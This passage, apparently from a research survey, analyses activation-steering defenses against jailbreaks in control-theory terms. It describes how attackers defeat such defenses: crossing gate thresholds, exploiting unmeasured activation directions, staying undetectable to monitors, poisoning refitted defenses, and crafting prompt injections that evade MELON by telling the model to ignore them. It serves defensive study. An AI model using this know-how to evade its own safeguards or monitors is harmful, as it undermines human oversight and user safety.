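With no margin, the filter works well only against ActorAttack. A margin of 0.001 helps against all three attacks but greatly reduces MMLU accuracy. A blocked question counts as wrong, so the drop means the stricter filter blocked nearly 30% of the MMLU questions that each model would have answered correctly. On Llama-3-8B, the score on a standard over-refusal test rose only from 7.8% to 9.6%, so that test alone would not have revealed most of the lost accuracy.

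Such a small margin matters because many readings are close to zero. In the heist conversation, the reading was −0.0010 for an acceptable question about how movie characters plan and 0.0002 for the request for an actual plan.

Hu and colleagues also tried an attack that used the filter's readings. At each turn, the attack generated three candidate messages and sent the one with the highest danger reading. On GPT-3.5-turbo with no margin, the attack success rate rose only from 43.0% to 43.5%. This is weak evidence of robustness, because a high reading makes the filter more likely to block a message, so an attacker trying to get past it would send the candidate with the lowest reading.

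Miah and colleagues tested the filter as a competing baseline on Llama-3.1-8B against seven multi-turn attacks. It reduced the average attack success rate from 74.9% to 50.6%, but the reduction varied widely between attacks. The rate fell from 86.7% to 7.5% for ICON, which wraps requests in an authoritative setting, but only from 98.3% to 87.4% for Chain-of-Attacks, which searches for a sequence of messages that works. Full compliance with harmless requests fell from 93.0% to 87.5%.

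The paper's own defense, TRACE, let 14.5% of attacks succeed and kept compliance at 93.3%. TRACE reads the whole conversation, including the model's replies, which may explain part of its advantage. It also uses a much larger network than the filter, and its training data included five of the seven attacks.

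## Model behavior that steering rules leave out

Most steering rules assume that a push along v lasts, that it changes little besides the intended behavior, and that doubling the push roughly doubles the effect. Model behavior that violates any of these assumptions counts as unmodeled dynamics. Researchers have measured violations of all three, either in models that were not under attack or with standard jailbreaks used only as a test.

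Unmodeled behavior makes a loop unstable only if it reverses or amplifies corrections and the loop keeps responding to the result. In the Rohrs example, a delay reversed the effect of the corrections, and the update law kept accumulating them. By contrast, if the model only weakens every correction by a fixed share, a fixed rule misses its target by a constant amount.

### Recovery in the middle of an answer

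A steered model sometimes stops, says it made a mistake and starts again. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, using 38 everyday questions, such as how to calculate a probability or organize a closet. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, each with its own direction. For each trial, they chose a feature unrelated to the question and added its direction to the activations at one layer for every generated token. They adjusted the strength for each feature until the model's first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for answering the question.

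In one trial, the researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B about probability while steering it toward body positions. It began writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and explained probability. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75. The steering was still on during the second attempt, which included an irrelevant reference to optics.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and about half of the restarts improved the answer, giving a recovery rate of 3.8%. The rate was below 1% in Llama-3.1-8B and in three Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 trials. Five models are too few to show whether size, architecture or training explains the difference between them. The recovery rate excludes any recovery without an explicit restart.

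In one control, McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer and let it continue. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model on the same questions, and about 95% of its restarts improved the answer. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, even if the model doesn't detect a change in its activations.

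The model's behavior after the restart is harder to explain. When the steered model continued from on-topic text that an unsteered model had written, its continuation scored 30.4 for relevance, compared with 8.7 without that text. The text it wrote after its own restarts scored 54.5. The restart may therefore do more than put relevant words in the context, although the last score comes only from successful recoveries, which probably raises it. Setting 26 features associated with self-correction to zero lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while removing random features with similar activity did not lower it.

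Prompting has a much larger effect. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it went off-topic raised its restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7% and its recovery rate from 3.8% to 14.8%. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same.

This recovery is a feedback loop inside the plant. Like the drift in the previous section, it acts through the generated text, but it opposes the steering instead of adding to it. If the steering vector is fixed, the recovery is an ordinary modeling error, because the vector doesn't respond to the restart. If a defense steered harder whenever the model moved away from a refusal, the defense and this loop could repeatedly counteract each other. The restart comes many tokens after the steering begins, and such a delay can cause oscillation. The experiments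 didn't include a defense that adjusts its strength this way.

The researchers also didn't include steering toward refusal. They removed abstract features from their pool because models rarely treat abstract steering as abnormal, and their example of an abstract feature was one for diplomatically rejecting a request. A refusal vector may therefore cause fewer restarts than a vector for body positions.

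### Detection without resistance

Training a model to detect steering doesn't make the model resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to report whether a vector had been added to their activations and which concept it represented. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts absent from its training, up from 7.9% before training, with no false alarms on unsteered prompts.

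The trained models were nevertheless easier to steer. On 150 factual questions, the researchers added vectors that pushed each model toward a particular wrong answer. For all five models, the trained version gave that answer more often than the original, by 4.3 to 25.4 percentage points. Part of the difference arose because strong steering often made the original models incoherent, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

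Fonseca Rivera and Africa also tested the original and trained versions of Qwen 2.5 32B on 100 harmful requests. Without steering, the original model complied with 1% and the trained model with 23%. With a compliance vector at its highest strength, the rates were 19% and 55%. They attribute the loss of safety mainly to fine-tuning itself, which can weaken refusal even when the training data are harmless. The rise from 1% to 23% therefore reflects a permanent change in the model, which would make any steering rule calibrated on the original model out of date.

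In Gemma 2 9B, they also compared a vector added at layer 28 with the change it caused at layer 41. The cosine similarity averaged only 0.44, so the later layers had rotated the change far from its original direction. A linear map plus a constant predicted the rotated change much better, with a similarity of 0.85. A controller whose model includes this rotation may therefore still work, but a defense that measures its correction along the original v would detect only part of it and might correct again.

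### Compensation by later layers

Researchers first saw later layers compensate in ablation experiments, which remove parts of a model. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that removing one attention layer caused another to make up for some of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the same effect for individual attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer. Some compensation occurred for many heads, but it was incomplete and varied between texts.

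These results suggested that a model reacts to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the opposition is there all along. They asked four models whether statements were true or false and found one or two neurons in each that carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. They then varied these neurons' activations with a dose s, where 1 is the normal value and −1 is the value for a matching statement with the opposite answer. Within that range, a later component's contribution to the verdict followed a straight line:

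E = b + γ·s

Here b is the part that doesn't depend on the dose, and γ is the component's fixed response to the dose. If γ is negative, the component counteracts the neurons even when they are unaltered, so removing their signal also removes the counteracting effect. Of 81 later components, 52 counteracted the neurons and 16 reinforced them. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two others with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. Beyond a dose of −1, the response leveled off.

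Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task and chose components associated with words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. If models oppose steering toward refusal in the same way, the steering would lose a fixed proportion of its effect. AdaSteer's constants would already account for this loss, because Zhao and colleagues fitted them to the steering strength at which the model actually refused.

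The leveling off matters more for a loop that keeps correcting. Suppose that later layers cancel 40% of a push, but never more than 0.4 in total. A push of 1 then has an effect of 0.6, and a push of 2 has an effect of 1.6. If a proportional controller with a gain of 2.5 acts on this system repeatedly, an error of 0.7 becomes −0.65, then 0.58, and shrinks toward zero, while an error of 0.9 becomes −0.95, then 1.03, and keeps growing. A test with small errors would miss this instability. The instability is simple overcorrection, without the drifting parameters of the Rohrs example, and it can't happen in this system at a gain of 2 or less.

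Strong steering can also do less harm than its size suggests. *MoRFI* (2026) used steering in Llama 3.1 8B to recover knowledge affected by fine-tuning. The best corrections were 1.9 to 3.9 times as large as the shift caused by fine-tuning, apparently without hurting recovery. The paper suggests that later layers may have absorbed the excess but leaves direct measurement to future work.

### Side effects on refusal

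A steering vector that changes one behavior can also change others that the steering rule doesn't measure. Control engineers call this coupling. For example, heating a room lowers its relative humidity, so a thermostat that measures only temperature can hold the room at exactly 20 °C while the air becomes too dry.

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, steered three models for purposes that had nothing to do with harmful requests. One vector, which they built from harmless instructions, made the models refuse less often. The other made them answer in JSON, a standard data format. Its strength depends on the input:

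h′ = h + (z − h·u)·u

where u is the JSON direction, with length 1, and z is the average reading for prompts that ask for JSON. The rule moves the reading to exactly z every time, so by its own measure it is a perfect controller.

Both vectors worked as intended. The JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON answers from 61% to 74% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the compliance vector lowered refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1% on Gemma-7B. But on 400 plain harmful requests, the JSON vector raised the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0% to 11.5%, and the compliance vector raised it on Llama-3-8B from 2% to 38.5%. An automated attack that rewrites prompts succeeded 77% of the time on Llama-2-7B-Chat without steering, 88.75% with the JSON vector, and 95% with the compliance vector.

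The compliance vector was meant to suppress refusals, so its result isn't surprising. The JSON result is better evidence of coupling. Suppose the model refuses when a score w·h is above some threshold. The JSON rule changes that score by (z − h·u)·(w·u). If w·u is −0.2 and the correction is 5, the score falls by 1, and the model answers a harmful prompt whose score was less than 1 above the threshold. Xiong and colleagues also found that steering changed the model's word choices most in the first few tokens, where a model usually begins to refuse or comply.

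In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested how well the geometry predicts such side effects. They applied vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. On plain harmful prompts, attack success usually changed by less than 15 percentage points. With simple template attacks, which wrap the request in fixed wording, some vectors raised it by more than 30 points. The largest changes were an increase of 57 points and a decrease of 50. Templates probably make the difference by bringing many prompts close to the refusal threshold, where a small shift can determine whether the model refuses.

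A vector's meaning was a poor predictor of its effect. For example, steering toward coordinating with other AI systems made models more resistant to jailbreaks. The vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction was a much better predictor. For one template attack, the correlation between this similarity and the change in attack success was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the models, so vectors pointing away from refusal made attacks more successful. The smallest model showed no clear relation. A vector that pointed toward refusal also made the Qwen models refuse more harmless requests.

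Removing the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction typically reduced the vector's effect on attack success by only 15% to 25%. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, and that later layers can transform other parts of the vector so that they also affect refusal.

A follow-up had more success by learning which direction to remove. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, searched for a direction r such that the vector v − (v·r)r, rescaled to the length of v, would keep the model refusing harmful prompts. The search also penalized loss of the intended behavior and increases in false refusals. Their method, which they call CAST, is unrelated to conditional activation steering. The table gives the average attack success rate in percent for three behaviors and seven test conditions.

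| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

Depending on the model, the corrected vectors kept an average of 88% to 113% of the intended effect. They also held up against three kinds of attack that the researchers hadn't used in training. Much of the coupling therefore comes from a part of the vector that the steering doesn't need.

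Coupling also works in the other direction. *SteeringSafety* (2025) found that steering refusal changed nearly every other behavior it measured, and that suppressing refusal worsened social behaviors such as sycophancy most consistently. A defense normally increases refusal, so its side effects may differ.

A single fixed vector can't cause runaway growth through coupling, because it shifts the other behavior once and doesn't respond to the result. Two feedback controllers can destabilize each other, however. Suppose that one controls refusal and the other controls format, that both read and correct the activation at every layer with gain K, and that the layers pass changes on unaltered. If c is the cosine similarity between their directions, the errors grow when

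K·(1 + |c|) > 2

Each controller alone tolerates a gain of up to 2. With c = 0.5, the limit for the pair is 1.33, so two controllers that passed separate tests at a gain of 1.5 would fail when used together.

### Where straight-line steering breaks down

Reversing a steering vector does not always reverse its effects, as it would if they were linear. On Llama-3.1-8B, Li and Kasneci found that the original vectors raised the success rate of one automated attack by 14.3 percentage points at a strength of 1 and by 12.7 points at −1. Moving the activations in either direction apparently disturbed refusal.

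Stronger steering can make a model's output incoherent. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B at several strengths and counted coherent answers to 313 harmful prompts. All 313 answers were coherent at a strength of 1, 63 at a strength of 3, and 4 at a strength of 5. The study counted an answer as misaligned only if it was harmful and coherent, so at most 4 answers could count as misaligned at a strength of 5. Incoherent text can also lower an attack success rate, as with SaP.

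One explanation is that training covers only part of activation space. Ordinary activations lie near a curved surface, or manifold, and a long push in a straight line moves them off it. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models steering by assuming that the later layers become less reliable as the activation moves away from this surface. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) offers more direct evidence from tasks such as finding the day four days after Monday. Steering along a fitted curve moved the model's answers smoothly from one concept to the next, while steering in a straight line produced outputs further from those of an unsteered model. A-LQR's local linear model therefore gives little information about the effect of a push large enough to leave the surface.

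A steering rule that aims at a target can avoid some unnecessary movement of the activations. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that, in tests on Qwen3.6-27B, uniform steering made the output less coherent at higher strengths, while two more selective rules shifted the activations with more control.

When the steering strength is fixed, pushing activations off the manifold is only a modeling error, though it can be a severe one. It becomes more dangerous when the strength responds to the result. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested strengths from 1 to 20 and found that the intended trait usually became stronger at first, peaked at a low or moderate strength, and then weakened, while coherence fell throughout. Past the peak, a rule that increases the strength when the trait is too weak will weaken it further.

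Suppose the behavior's level is y = 2λ − λ², which peaks at λ = 1, and the target is 0.75. After each answer, a defense adds half of the shortfall to λ. If λ starts at 1.4, it gradually falls to 0.5, where y equals the target. If λ starts at 1.6, y is only 0.64, so the defense raises λ to 1.66, which lowers y to 0.57. λ then rises to 1.74 and 1.90, and keeps growing. This closely resembles the classical instability, because λ accumulates an error that its own corrections increase.

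### When a vector fails on some inputs

A steering vector can have the wrong effect even at moderate strength. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined 36 datasets of assistant behaviors and personality traits, using Llama 2-7B-Chat. Earlier work had shown that vectors with a good average effect could do nothing on some inputs and have the opposite of the intended effect on others.

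Two properties of the training activations predicted how reliable a vector would be. Each pair of examples, one with the behavior and one without, gives its own difference in activations, and steering was more reliable when these differences pointed in similar directions. It was also more reliable when activations with the behavior overlapped less with those without it along the vector. Changing the style of the training prompts produced vectors with different directions but similar performance, so better prompts alone are unlikely to solve the problem. Braun concludes that one fixed shift is too simple for behaviors that the model doesn't represent along a straight line.

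A designer can check both properties before deployment, but only on the calibration data. Even in AdaSteer, a better estimate of the steering strength λ can't help if the steering direction v is wrong for a prompt.

If a correction pushes the model in the opposite direction from the one intended, a fixed rule again produces an error of limited size. In a feedback loop, the reversal violates the adaptive thermostat's requirement that the engineer know the sign of b. If the effect of a correction is −0.5 times its intended size and the gain is 1, each correction multiplies the error by 1.5. An adaptive controller would respond by raising its strength, which would make the error grow faster.

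Steering can also fail for reasons other than a reversed effect. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorted the prompts on which steering failed into four groups. The largest group, with 30% to 90% of failures depending on the type of concept, contained prompts whose activations pointed away from the steering direction. The paper attributes this to the model not encoding the concept for those prompts. If so, steering more strongly may not help.

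Another 10% to 27% of failures fell into what the paper calls a chaotic regime, where the model was highly sensitive to small changes in its activations but steering had almost no effect on the intended behavior. This sensitivity suggests that layer-to-layer control could become unstable, but the paper measured failed steering, not a feedback loop with growing corrections.

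## What an attacker can do by choosing the input

The failures in the previous section occurred without anyone searching for them, but an attacker can search for failures by trying one prompt after another. Classical adaptive control has no such opponent. Rohrs and colleagues give the 60 Hz hum of the electricity supply as an example of a disturbance that designers cannot keep out. The hum can destabilize a controller, but it stays at 60 Hz whether or not that is the most damaging frequency.

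Input-to-state stability covers any pattern of disturbances whose size is bounded, but its bound on the error describes the worst pattern, which rarely occurs by chance. Consider the loop e(k+1) = 0.9·e(k) + w(k), where the magnitude of w is at most 1. If w is +1 or −1 at random, the size of the error is typically about 2.3. An attacker can instead choose inputs that make w equal +1 at every step, so that the error approaches 10.

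One newer branch of control theory does assume an adversary. *Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances* (Agarwal, Bullins and colleagues, 2019) shows how to control a linear system when an adversary picks the disturbances. Its guarantee is a regret bound, which limits how much worse the controller does than the best of a set of alternative controllers, so it offers little protection if all the alternatives fail too.

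An attacker who chooses the input can move a sensor reading across a gate's threshold, change the activations in directions the sensor doesn't measure, make the steering defense overcorrect, or, if the defense keeps learning, distort the data it learns from.

### Moving a reading across a gate

A small change in the value CAST measures from the input can switch off its correction completely. AdaSteer's correction has no such sudden jump, but on LLaMA-3.1 a shift of 7 units along the rejection direction takes λ_r from its maximum to its minimum.

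A random change to the activation rarely crosses a threshold because little of it points in the direction that changes the reading. Suppose the reading is v·h, where h is the activation and v is a vector of length 1, and the reading is a distance m from the threshold. The shortest change that crosses the threshold has length m and points along v. A random change typically moves the reading by only 1/√d of its own length, where d is the number of entries in the activation, so it must be about √d times as long to cross. For LLaMA-3.1, which has 4,096 entries, that is 64 times as long.

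*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) calculates a similar ratio for a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs. Random noise had to be at least 15 times as large as the smallest deliberately chosen change that fooled the classifier before it altered more than 1% of decisions. A designer who tests a gate only with random variations will therefore overestimate its safety margin.

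Moving the reading across the threshold helps an attacker only if the model can still give a harmful answer when the reading is on the harmless side. If the reading captured exactly what makes an answer harmful, any prompt that moved it to that side would also get a harmless answer.

### Directions the sensor doesn't read

Suppose an activation has two entries, h₁ and h₂. The sensor reads h₁, but the model answers safely only when

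y = h₁ + c·h₂ ≥ 1

Suppose c is 0.5 and the defense keeps h₁ at 2 or above, as activation capping would. On the calibration prompts, h₂ stays between −1 and 1, so y is at least 1.5 and every answer is safe. If an attacker finds a prompt with h₁ = 2 and h₂ = −4, y falls to 0 and the answer is harmful, even though h₁ still meets the defense's minimum.

The guarantee on h₁ still holds, but it doesn't limit y unless the designer also knows a limit on h₂. Here the answer is safe as long as h₂ is at least −2. Neither a higher gain nor an integral term would help, because the error in h₁ is zero. Raising the minimum for h₁ to 3 would stop this prompt but not one with h₂ = −5, and it would require larger corrections on harmless prompts.

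Calibration data may not reveal the problem. If h₁ and h₂ vary independently across the calibration prompts, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, the correlation between h₁ and y is 0.99. The sensor looks nearly perfect because h₂ varies so little in those prompts.

*Risk Assessment of Stealthy Attacks on Uncertain Control Systems* (2021) describes the same structure with two outputs. The performance output measures the harm, and the defender monitors the detection output. The attacker tries to maximize the performance output while keeping the detection output below a threshold.

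AdaSteer measures two directions, which leaves 4,094 of LLaMA-3.1's 4,096 dimensions unmeasured at any one layer. Most of them may have no effect on refusal, but an attacker needs only one that does. *HARC* (2026) found that the directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge in some layers, most of all in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. It hypothesizes that some jailbreaks suppress refusal whether or not the model still represents the request as harmful. A defense that measures only refusal would then have trouble telling such a jailbreak from a harmless request, because the model isn't inclined to refuse either one.

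### Undetectable disturbances

*Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) shows when an attack can stay hidden from every possible monitor, using linear models of systems such as power grids and water networks. It calls an attack undetectable if the system could have produced the same measurements in normal operation from some other starting state. In one simulated example, the attacker steals water from a reservoir without detection.

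A static monitor checks the measurements at each moment separately. It can't detect any attack that changes only the system's state, because the measurements at a single moment always match some possible state. A dynamic monitor uses a model of how the state evolves to compare measurements over time. An attack can evade it only by staying within the system's zero dynamics, which are the internal motions that leave every measurement at zero.

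The two-entry example shows the difference. Suppose that the next layer computes

new h₁ = h₁ + 0.3·h₂

while h₂ stays the same. The attacker's prompt, with h₁ = 2 and h₂ = −4, gives a reading of 0.8 at the next layer. A monitor that knows this rule can work backward from the drop of 1.2 and find that h₂ is −4. If the coefficient were 0 instead of 0.3, h₂ would never affect h₁, and no number of readings of h₁ would reveal it.

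The definition needs a small change for language models, because every prompt is a legitimate input. A harmful prompt is undetectable to a given sensor if some harmless prompt would produce the same readings. CAST takes one reading at one layer, so it is comparable to a static monitor. Reading several layers helps only if the unread directions influence the read ones between those layers.

Pasqualetti and colleagues also prove that a monitor gains nothing in the worst case by injecting secret test signals. In a linear system, the response to the test signal adds to the response to the attack, so it carries no information about the attack. This argument fails for nonlinear systems such as language models, so test signals might reveal more there.

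Nonlinear systems can have the same problem. Khazraei and Pajic (2023), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks*, found that an attacker with full knowledge of a system can do damage undetected when the system needs feedback to stay stable. Their attacker falsifies the sensor's readings directly, whereas a prompt can change a steering defense's readings only by changing the model's activations.

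### Provoking too much correction

An attacker may want the defense to overreact. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) distinguishes attacks that cause missed detections from attacks that cause false alarms. Enough false alarms can force an operator to switch the defense off.

Someone who triggers needless refusals in a private chat mostly disrupts their own conversation. The risk is greater when the attacker's text enters another person's context, for example through a web page that an AI agent reads while working for a user. The defense might then make the model refuse the user's harmless task or damage the text of its answer.

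How much damage an attacker can do depends on whether the steering rule limits the size of its correction. CAST's correction always has the same strength, so the designer can see the worst effect of a false alarm by steering every prompt. Doing this on Hermes 2 Pro made the model refuse 91.80% of harmless requests. AdaSteer also limits its correction, by clipping it. BarrierSteer's correction has no upper limit, so an attacker could look for inputs where the barrier is negative and nearly flat, which produce the largest corrections.

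### Distorting the data a defense learns from

Some defenses, unlike AdaSteer and CAST, refit themselves in deployment, which exposes them to another kind of attack. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers can distort safeguards that companies retrain on newly observed jailbreaks, causing false alarms or misses.

Kloft and Laskov calculate how far such an attack can go against a simple detector. The detector uses the average of its training data as a center, accepts new points within a radius r of it, and updates the center with each point it accepts. The attacker's best strategy is to drag the center toward a target with points just inside the radius. If AdaSteer recomputed its origin μ from live prompts, μ would be the same kind of center.

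The table gives the attacker's minimum effort. The middle columns assume that all new data come from the attacker and count attack points in multiples of n. Here n is the number of initial training points if the detector keeps all its data, and the window size if it keeps a fixed amount. The last column gives the share of new data that the attacker must supply, on average, when a fixed-window detector also receives harmless data.

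| Distance to move the center | Attack points, all data kept | Attack points, fixed window | Share of new data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5r | 0.65n | 0.5n | 33% |
| 1r | 1.7n | 1n | 50% |
| 2r | 6.4n | 2n | 67% |
| 4r | 54n | 4n | 80% |

Keeping all the data makes large shifts very difficult, but it also makes the detector slow to adapt to real changes in use. Limiting the attacker's share of the data gives stronger protection. If that share is ν, the expected displacement never exceeds ν/(1 − ν) radii, however long the attack lasts. At 5%, the limit is about 0.05 radii. This bound assumes that the detector keeps accepting harmless data as the center moves. Kloft and Laskov prove a similar bound for detectors that stop learning when false alarms become too frequent.

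When a defense retrains on the prompts it receives, an attacker's influence depends on their share of the training data, which can be much larger than their share of traffic. Suppose an attacker sends 1% of all prompts, and the defense retrains only on prompts it flags. If it flags all of the attacker's prompts and 1% of everyone else's, about half of its training data comes from the attacker.

### Why persistent excitation stops helping

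Persistent excitation, the condition that inputs vary enough to reveal the parameters of the system being controlled, prevents parameter drift when the designer chooses the inputs in good faith. Boyd and Sastry (1986), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Parameter Convergence in Adaptive Control*, show that the parameters converge to their correct values if the reference signal contains enough frequencies.

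The condition ensures that only one set of parameters fits the data, as Russo and Proutiere explain for least-squares estimation in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods* (2021). The data can still be false. Suppose a heater raises the temperature by 1 degree per unit of heat, but someone has falsified the records to show a fall of 1 degree per unit. If the data are varied, only an effect of −1 will fit them, and it will fit perfectly, so the designer will build a controller that turns up the heat when the room is too warm.

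*Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for linear plants, an attacker can falsify the recorded states so that every controller that would stabilize the plant those records describe destabilizes the real one. This holds even when the experiment is persistently exciting, and the attacker doesn't need a model of the plant or knowledge of the designer's method. In simulations by Russo and Proutiere, signals with more excitation sometimes made poisoning more effective.

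These attackers edit stored data. A chatbot's users usually can't, but they choose the inputs, and the labels often come from a classifier that makes mistakes. An attacker can also withhold excitation. In Tsakalis's example, an error built up unnoticed during a quiet period and appeared only when the signal grew, and an attacker could arrange both the quiet period and its end.

Robust estimation can restore some of the protection if most of the data are uncorrupted. *Prevailing against Adversarial Noncentral Disturbances* (2024) fits a linear system by minimizing absolute errors instead of squared ones, which makes large outliers count for less. The method recovers the system exactly, whatever the adversary's disturbances, if the probability of an attack at each step is below one half. *Outlier-Robust Linear System Identification Under Heavy-tailed Noise* (2025) lets an adversary corrupt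 a share η of the recorded runs and proves that this adds an error of order √η. However, the largest share the proof permits shrinks with the square of the number of state variables. This limit might be acceptable for a defense that fits a few constants, but it would permit almost no corruption in a model of all 4,096 entries.

### What prompts can't reach

The two-entry example lets the attacker pick any value of h₂, but a real attacker has less freedom. Prompts consist of discrete tokens, they have to convey the harmful request, and some activations may be impossible to produce.

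Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that if you add a steering vector to a model's activations on one prompt, almost surely no other prompt produces exactly the resulting activations. There are only countably many possible prompts, so their activations form a countable set of points in a continuous space, and a shifted point almost never lands on another one. In tests on three small models, they could reconstruct a prompt from its natural activations, but their search found no match for steered activations, even at the first token.

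But an attacker doesn't need an exact match. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens, and any one that lands on the wrong side of a boundary is enough. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work. They also found that prompts can produce similar behavior through different activations. As they added more examples of harmful answers to the prompt, the model complied more often, but its activations moved further from those that steering produced.

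An attacker who can move activations in only some directions may not be at much of a disadvantage. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) analyzes an adversary who can choose changes only within a random subspace. For a flat boundary, the shortest successful change is √(d/k) times as long as with full freedom, where d is the total number of dimensions and k is the number available to the adversary. With 256 of 4,096 dimensions, it is only 4 times as long. Prompts don't move activations in random subspaces, so the true factor could be larger or smaller.

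Experience with discrete inputs in computer security supports the same conclusion. Kloft and Laskov attacked their detector with real web requests, so they could not use the many feature vectors that match no valid request. The attack still worked, though it progressed at about half the theoretical rate.

*Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) found that every open-weight model tested could, when instructed, raise a concept in its activations or suppress it to its baseline level. The 25 models scored between 0.059 and 0.538 for overall control, with large differences between directions, and almost none could confine the change to a chosen layer. This limit could help a defense that reads several layers, although an optimized prompt might still be able to confine the change.

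Several papers study which outputs, rather than which activations, prompts can reach. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) points out that this depends on how much of the text the user controls and whether the user can keep adding to it during the conversation. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) found that four or fewer added tokens could make some of the least likely next tokens the most likely. However, *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) found that control by prompting was fragile and varied greatly between tasks. It counted an output as reachable if a prompt could produce a result within a set tolerance of it.

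One method estimates reachability from random samples. If outputs fall into ten categories, 528 random prompts are enough to find every category that occurs at least 1% of the time, with 95% confidence. Such a sample is useful for judging ordinary control, but an attacker searches for the rare prompts it misses.

A more practical limit on the attacker is that the input must still convey the request. A heavily disguised request may get past the defense but produce a useless answer. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measures this effect as the share of a model's baseline usefulness lost after a successful jailbreak. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that the loss shrinks as models become more capable, so this limit is a weak safeguard for the future.

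### Testable predictions

The theory leads to seven predictions about attacks on steering defenses.

1. Prompts optimized against a defense will defeat it far more often than random rewordings that move the activations equally far. Similar success rates would refute this.

2. Most successful defense-aware attacks on a gated defense will leave the gate closed. The prediction is wrong if most of them succeed while the gate is open and the correction is at full strength.

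3. Defenses that keep a reading within fixed limits will sometimes produce harmful answers while the reading is within those limits. To refute this, researchers would have to find that optimized attacks succeed only when the reading leaves its limits.

4. Among defenses that stop static attacks equally well, those that compare readings across layers or tokens will be harder to defeat than those that take a single reading. If attackers need no more queries against the first group, the prediction fails.

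5. The worst input an attacker can find will damage harmless use more when the correction has no upper limit than when it has a low one. Equal damage in both cases, after an equally thorough search, would count against this.

6. Other users' earlier prompts will affect how a refitted defense handles a new conversation, and the effect will grow with the attacker's share of the training data. They will have no effect on a fixed rule. Either a fixed rule that changes or a refitted defense that is insensitive to the attacker's share would contradict the prediction.

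7. Attackers limited to prompts will succeed less often than attackers who can edit activations directly, but the difference will shrink as the number of queries grows. The limits on what prompts can reach are less important than they seem if there is no difference even with few queries, and more important if the difference stays the same however many queries the attacker makes.

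## Results against attackers who know the defense

A defense that stops every static attack in a test can still fail against an attacker who adapts to it. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) tested PIGuard, a classifier that screens text for prompt injection, on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. No static attack succeeded, but an automated attacker that could revise its text after seeing which attempts worked succeeded 28.0% of the time. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the attacker also saw PIGuard's confidence score and succeeded 71% of the time. The two papers used different models, so the extra information may not explain the whole difference.

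MELON, another defense in *The Attacker Moves Second*, allows a cleaner comparison of attacks made with and without knowledge of the defense. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarize the tool outputs. If the agent makes the same tool calls, MELON flags the outputs as containing an injection. An automated search for injections succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON. When given information about how MELON works, the search produced injections that instructed the model to ignore them when summarizing, and it succeeded 95% of the time.

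None of the 12 defenses in that paper steers activations at run time. The most thorough defense-aware tests of steering are those of CounterSteer, which Mark Russinovich of Microsoft developed.

### What a defense-aware test needs

A test result means little unless the paper says what the attacker could see. *The Attacker Moves Second* distinguishes attackers who can read the model's weights and activations, those who see its output probabilities, and those who see only the text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol for defenses that control an agent's actions, in which the attacker knows the defense's policy and optimizes text against the deployed system with the defense running. Many papers instead run a standard attack such as GCG without adapting it to the defense.

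A failed attack is evidence of robustness only if the attack was strong, and automated attacks are still unreliable. On a subset of the scenarios in *The Attacker Moves Second*, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human participants collectively broke every scenario.

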